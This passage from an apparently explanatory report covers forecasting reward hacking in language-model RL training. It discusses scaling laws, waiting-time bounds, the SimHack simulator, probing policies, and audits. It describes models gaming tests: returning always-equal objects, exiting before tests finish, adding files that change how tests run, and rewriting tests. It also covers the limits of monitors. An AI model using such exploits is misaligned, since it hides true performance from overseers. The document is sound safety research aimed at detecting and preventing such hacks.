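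Extrapolating a fitted curve also assumes that the policy keeps behaving in the same kind of way. Gao and colleagues warned that a policy able to manipulate the proxy might cause phase changes, and advised caution in extrapolating their laws. They thought their own models were too weak to manipulate the proxy, but found it entirely plausible that later systems could.

This warning ties the danger to capability, but the opportunity to tamper seems to matter as much. Models of 3 to 8 billion parameters have since rigged tests in environments that let them edit the test file. Newer models of that size are more capable than those from 2022, but editing a test file is simple. A fixed reward model that only reads text gives the policy much less to tamper with, so a forecast of gradual decline is safer there than with a verifier that runs the policy's code.

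A good fit to the early part of a run doesn't show whether such a change is coming. The curve is still useful as a baseline, because a gold reward clearly below it means that something other than the fitted decline has started. To detect this, the developer has to keep measuring gold reward after making the forecast.

### Forecasting a waiting time

If an exploit takes over with the same probability p at every step, whatever happened before, the chance of n steps without a takeover is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 1,000 steps without one, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence that p is at most about 0.003, because at that value a run of 1,000 steps would avoid a takeover only about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If p were 0.003, the chance of a takeover in the next 1,000 steps would be about 95%.

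| Steps without an onset | Upper bound on risk per step | Highest chance of onset in the next 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0030 | 95% |
| 3,000 | 0.0010 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 | 26% |
| 58,000 | 0.00005 | 5% |

For the bound to fall to 5%, the clean record has to be about 58 times as long as the forecast. A thousand clean steps therefore allow a forecast of only the next 17 steps. The longest run described above, at 3,535 steps, would allow a forecast of about 60.

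Unlike the upper bound, a best guess depends on what the developer believed beforehand. A developer who thought every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely would put the chance of an onset in the next 1,000 steps at 50%. One who thought p equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale between one in a million and one in a hundred would put it at about 11%. Both have the same clean record, so it can't show which of them is right.

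Repeating the run helps if the risk is constant, because ten clean runs of 1,000 steps would then be as informative as one clean run of 10,000. But if the risk rises late in training, ten short runs give no information about the risk at step 1,500.

### Why the risk changes during a run

The proxy starts to fail some time after the policy discovers an exploit. In the earlier example, an exploit that starts at one in a million responses and gains 0.1 in log-odds per step needs about 138 steps to reach half of all responses. A thousand clean steps would therefore show only that no such exploit started growing in the first 862 or so. One that started later could still be growing.

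As the policy improves at the real task, the risk can rise or fall, depending on the exploit. An exploit that earns the same full marks as an honest solution loses its advantage as honest solutions become common. One that earns a bonus on top of the normal score, like Prime Intellect's planted word, spreads fastest when the legitimate score is out of reach or already at its maximum. The risk from this second kind may be highest once the ordinary reward curve has levelled off, when the run looks most stable.

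The training recipe introduces further changes. Deng and colleagues gradually lowered the learning rate over each run, so late updates moved the policy less, which should slow any exploit found late. But they suspect that putting easy problems first made hacking worse because the hard problems, where honest solutions are rare, came together near the end. The policy may also become skilled enough to carry out exploits that were beyond it at the start, as the larger networks did on the highway ramp.

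The average risk across a set of runs can fall even when the risk in each run does not. Suppose half of a company's recipes have a risk of 1% per step and the rest have none. Across all runs, the risk at the first step is 0.5%. After 300 steps, exploits have taken over about 95% of the runs with the risky recipes, so the average risk among the remaining clean runs is below 0.05%. A developer who didn't know which recipes were risky might wrongly conclude that training becomes safer with time.

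### Measuring an exploit while it is rare

If an exploit grows steadily from a rare start, a developer can estimate its growth before it affects the reward curve. Suppose it starts at 0.01% of responses and gains 0.1 in log-odds per step. A sample of 100,000 responses at step 0 would contain about 10 hacks, and another at step 20 about 74. Extending a line through the two log-odds gives a forecast of 50% at step 92. Random variation in the two counts would typically put that forecast between steps 80 and 110. This is a useful warning, but the two samples together contain about four times as many responses as the whole 200-step LeetCode run.

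The forecast also depends on the growth law. Under the plain policy gradient, 1/h falls at a constant rate while the exploit is rare. The same two measurements take 1/h from 10,000 to about 1,350 in 20 steps, which would put the takeover at about step 23 rather than step 92. A third sample at step 10 would barely separate the two laws, since the plain policy gradient predicts 18 hacks in 100,000 responses and the other law predicts 27. When the growth law is uncertain, the only safe assumption when the rate rises is that the takeover could come soon.

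Counting rare hacks directly takes many samples, so EleutherAI tried importance sampling, which makes a rare event common and then corrects for the change. The researchers gave the policy the opening words of a line of reasoning that might lead to an exploit, let it finish the response, and recorded whether it hacked. They then weighted each hack by the probability that the policy would write that opening unprompted, divided by the probability that the source of the openings would write it. If the policy would write an opening once in ten million attempts and the source once in a thousand, each hack counts as 0.0001.

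The openings came from a copy of the policy fine-tuned on exploits without reasoning. When this copy reasoned before answering, its reasoning often led toward exploits but still resembled the original policy's. The table compares the estimates with rates measured by sampling responses directly.

| Step | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
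| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

The early estimates are useless as absolute rates because those at steps 1 and 15 are about 100,000 times too low. The later estimates exceed 100%, which is impossible. Most early exploits came without any reasoning about cheating, so openings that mention cheating did not capture the usual way those exploits happened. The combined estimate also fell a thousandfold between steps 6 and 15 while the real rate was rising.

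The trends for individual kinds of exploit were more useful. For each kind, the researchers fitted a line through the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever exceed 10%. It did in 6 cases and didn't in 10, which gives 60 pairs of one case from each group. With the fewest checkpoints, the slope ranked 90% of the pairs correctly, and with one more it ranked all of them correctly. Openings written by Claude, a model from a different developer, did no better than chance.

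The researchers consider this test too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from a model they had trained on ordinary data, so the method mostly had to distinguish a model trained on exploits from one that wasn't. Only two came from the exploit-trained model. The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, partly because its learning curve was more predictable. EleutherAI's earlier reinforcement learning runs had produced very little hacking to predict. The method has not yet been tested on the case that matters, a single reinforcement learning run in which some exploits spread and others don't.

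### Simulating a recipe in advance

Deng and colleagues forecast onset before training starts. For each training prompt, their simulator, SimHack, stores the probabilities of three outcomes: a correct solution, a hack and anything else. It doesn't represent the policy's weights. The starting probabilities come from responses sampled before training.

At each simulated step, the program takes the prompts that the recipe schedules and draws outcomes at random from their current probabilities. It converts these outcomes to GRPO-style advantages and then updates every prompt, including those outside the batch. Let Δ be the change so far in the log-odds of hacking on one prompt, measured against the "anything else" outcome. Leaving out some smoothing over steps, the update is

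Δ(next) = Δ + ρ(AΔ + b).

Here ρ follows the learning-rate schedule, A strengthens or weakens the changes that training has already made, and b adds new ones. A and b depend on the outcomes in the batch. The simulator estimates from real runs how strongly a rewarded hack on one prompt raises hacking on each of the others. If A were zero and b constant, the log-odds would grow by the same amount each step and the hack rate would follow the logistic curve. SimHack extends the third view to a setting where growth depends on chance, the order of the prompts and how learning on one prompt carries over to others.

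The researchers' 325 real runs covered 33 recipes and more than 19 million responses. For their main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model under one recipe. They then simulated the 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes that differed in prompt order, learning rate and the number of responses per prompt. For comparison, they used five real runs of each recipe to predict the onset in five others.

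| | SimHack | Five real runs of the same recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Same, without the low-learning-rate recipe | 12.9% | 26.9% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss on the 20th percentile of onset | 0.079 | 0.083 |

The second row is calculated from the results for each recipe except the one where both methods had zero error. The rank correlation measures how well each method orders the recipes from earliest to latest onset, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

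SimHack can beat real runs of the recipe it predicts because a median of five real runs is a noisy estimate, while SimHack's median comes from 100 simulated runs. Its advantage therefore reflects how much onset varies by chance as well as how good the simulator is. On the more cautious 20th percentile, the two methods were about equal, with SimHack doing better on four recipes and worse on three.

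SimHack's forecasts also helped the researchers delay hacking by changing the order of training prompts. They designed several orders, used the simulator to pick four, and tested those in real training runs. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than under four standard orders, and the share of correct, honest solutions just before it began was slightly higher.

Deng and colleagues found that a higher initial hack rate doesn't always bring an earlier onset, which seems to conflict with Prime Intellect's finding that more common words took over sooner. But Prime Intellect compared different words under the same policy and recipe, whereas Deng and colleagues compared different policies and recipes. Even within one recipe, the starting rate was a poor basis for extrapolation. For words that began above 1%, Prime Intellect found that each doubling of the starting frequency saved about three to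 five steps. "Midnight" took 18 steps, and "Tuesday" was about ten times rarer, so the trend predicts 28 to 34 steps for "Tuesday", but it took more than 100.

The simulator has more serious limits as a general forecasting tool. Deng and colleagues fitted it to two known loopholes with detectors they had written for them, so it can't forecast an exploit that the detectors would miss. The influences it learns are specific to particular prompts, so the new recipe has to use the same prompts. If none of the initial responses to a prompt is a hack, the simulator substitutes a small positive probability of hacking for zero, and the forecast depends partly on the value chosen.

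The initial sample is also large. For the test-rewriting loophole, the researchers collected 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems. The total, about a million, is roughly 20 times as many as a typical run generates. The ten reference runs used about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model. That comparison excludes the initial sample, but a developer comparing many recipes for the same starting policy needs to collect that sample only once.

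### Probing the policy before it hacks

A forecast can also come from the policy itself. Beigi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests and three loopholes that the prompt didn't mention. A program could return an object that counts as equal to anything, exit before the tests finished, or add a file that changes how the tests run. They questioned saved copies of the policy about a fixed set of hacks and scored each copy by the fraction of hacks for which it recognized that the program failed the task, that the tests would accept it anyway, and why. Two other language models graded the answers.

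These abilities appeared one after another. The policy's judgement of correctness passed a set threshold near step 27, its predictions about the tests near step 47, and its explanations of the loopholes near step 103. The combined score reached 0.35 near step 124. Sustained hacking, defined as a hack rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began near step 164. The researchers report that nearby score thresholds gave the same order.

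A lead of 40 steps is useful only if the score adds information beyond the hack rate, which is easier to measure. To check this, the researchers grouped 200 checkpoints from before onset by their current hack rate and score, then looked at the hack rate 20 steps later.

| Current hack rate | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
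| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A policy with a high score that rarely hacked went on to hack more than a policy with a low score that already hacked several times as often. This comparison doesn't control for training step. High-scoring checkpoints probably come from later in training, so in runs that share a recipe, the step count might predict later hacking nearly as well as the score.

The lead is also shorter when measured against true reward. The gold pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100, so it was already falling when the score reached 0.35, and it eventually dropped to 0.12. Programs that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones became more common before outright hacks did. Anyone with access to the complete tests would have seen the decline sooner by running them than by questioning the policy.

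The score is a better measure of how ready the policy is to hack than of when it will. At about step 180, the researchers switched one copy of the policy to the gold reward. Within 20 steps, its hack rate fell from 40% to 6%, and it later reached 3%, but the score stayed near 0.73. When they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. In other copies, they closed two of the three loopholes, and hacking moved to the remaining one. The policy's grasp of that loophole increased 12 to 17 steps before it began using the loophole more.

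After a developer repairs an exploit during a run, the hack rate can look as low as it did at the start even though the next takeover is much closer. A forecast that treats the repaired policy as new would therefore be too optimistic. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, avoids this problem if the checkpoint is early enough.

The probe also requires a set of known hacks, and all the experiments used programming tasks with the same kind of tests. A loophole missing from the fixed set might still raise the score if the policy learns something general about what the tests fail to catch, but these experiments don't establish that.

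### What the verifier's scores can't reveal

Every forecasting method above relied on some check other than the training reward. Gao and colleagues used a gold model, EleutherAI used a secure verifier, and the Deng and Beigi teams used the full tests. Moya and colleagues prove that such a check is necessary, because even the full training record, including every prompt, response, verifier decision, gradient and set of weights, isn't enough to determine whether any accepted responses are wrong.

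The argument compares two situations with the same verifier. In the first, every response the verifier accepts is correct, while in the second, some are hacks. Training uses only the verifier's decisions, so it unfolds the same way in both. A monitor that uses only the record must therefore raise the alarm equally often in each, and its detection rate in the second situation equals its false-alarm rate in the first.

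Knowing that hacks exist isn't enough to identify them either. For any accepted response, some assignment of correct and incorrect labels fits the record and leaves the monitor wrong at least half the time. Controlling hacks is no easier. A correction that reduces hacks under one assignment would reduce correct answers under another that swaps the two, so no rule based on the record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without risking correct responses. This includes penalties that only limit how far the policy moves.

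The theorem assumes that the monitor has no outside knowledge of the task. A developer who reads a program that exits before the tests run knows that it isn't a solution, and that knowledge is an independent check. Automatic alarms also rely on outside knowledge, since a jump in KL divergence or a sudden rise in the pass rate is suspicious only because people have some idea of what honest learning looks like. These signals can show a developer where to look, but someone still has to determine whether the responses are correct.

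Even a small independent audit can measure true reward. Suppose the verifier accepts 80% of responses, and an audit of 300 accepted ones finds 30 hacks. If the verifier never rejects correct answers, true reward is about 72%, give or take three percentage points. Repeated audits like this would give a developer the points needed to fit the gradual curve. If the audit finds no hacks, hacks probably make up less than 1% of accepted responses, but many exploits start at rates far below 1%.

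Audits can also correct the training. Moya and colleagues adjust each update to make audited hacks less likely, but first remove any part of the adjustment that would slow the growth in acceptance. Since accepted responses are either correct or hacks, reducing hacks without slowing acceptance increases correct answers. In the digit-replacement task, ordinary GRPO ended with 2.2% of answers correct. The adjusted training reached 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. The audits were always right in this experiment.

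How often to audit depends on how quickly an exploit could spread. With growth of 0.1 in log-odds per step, an exploit takes 46 steps to go from 1% to 50% of responses, so the whole rise could happen between audits spaced 100 steps apart. An audit of 300 responses every 20 steps would have at least a 95% chance of catching the exploit by the time it reached about 7%. At 256 responses per step, that is about 6% of all responses. If growth accelerates as it does under the plain policy gradient, the same rise could take only a step or two, and the developer would have to audit every step.
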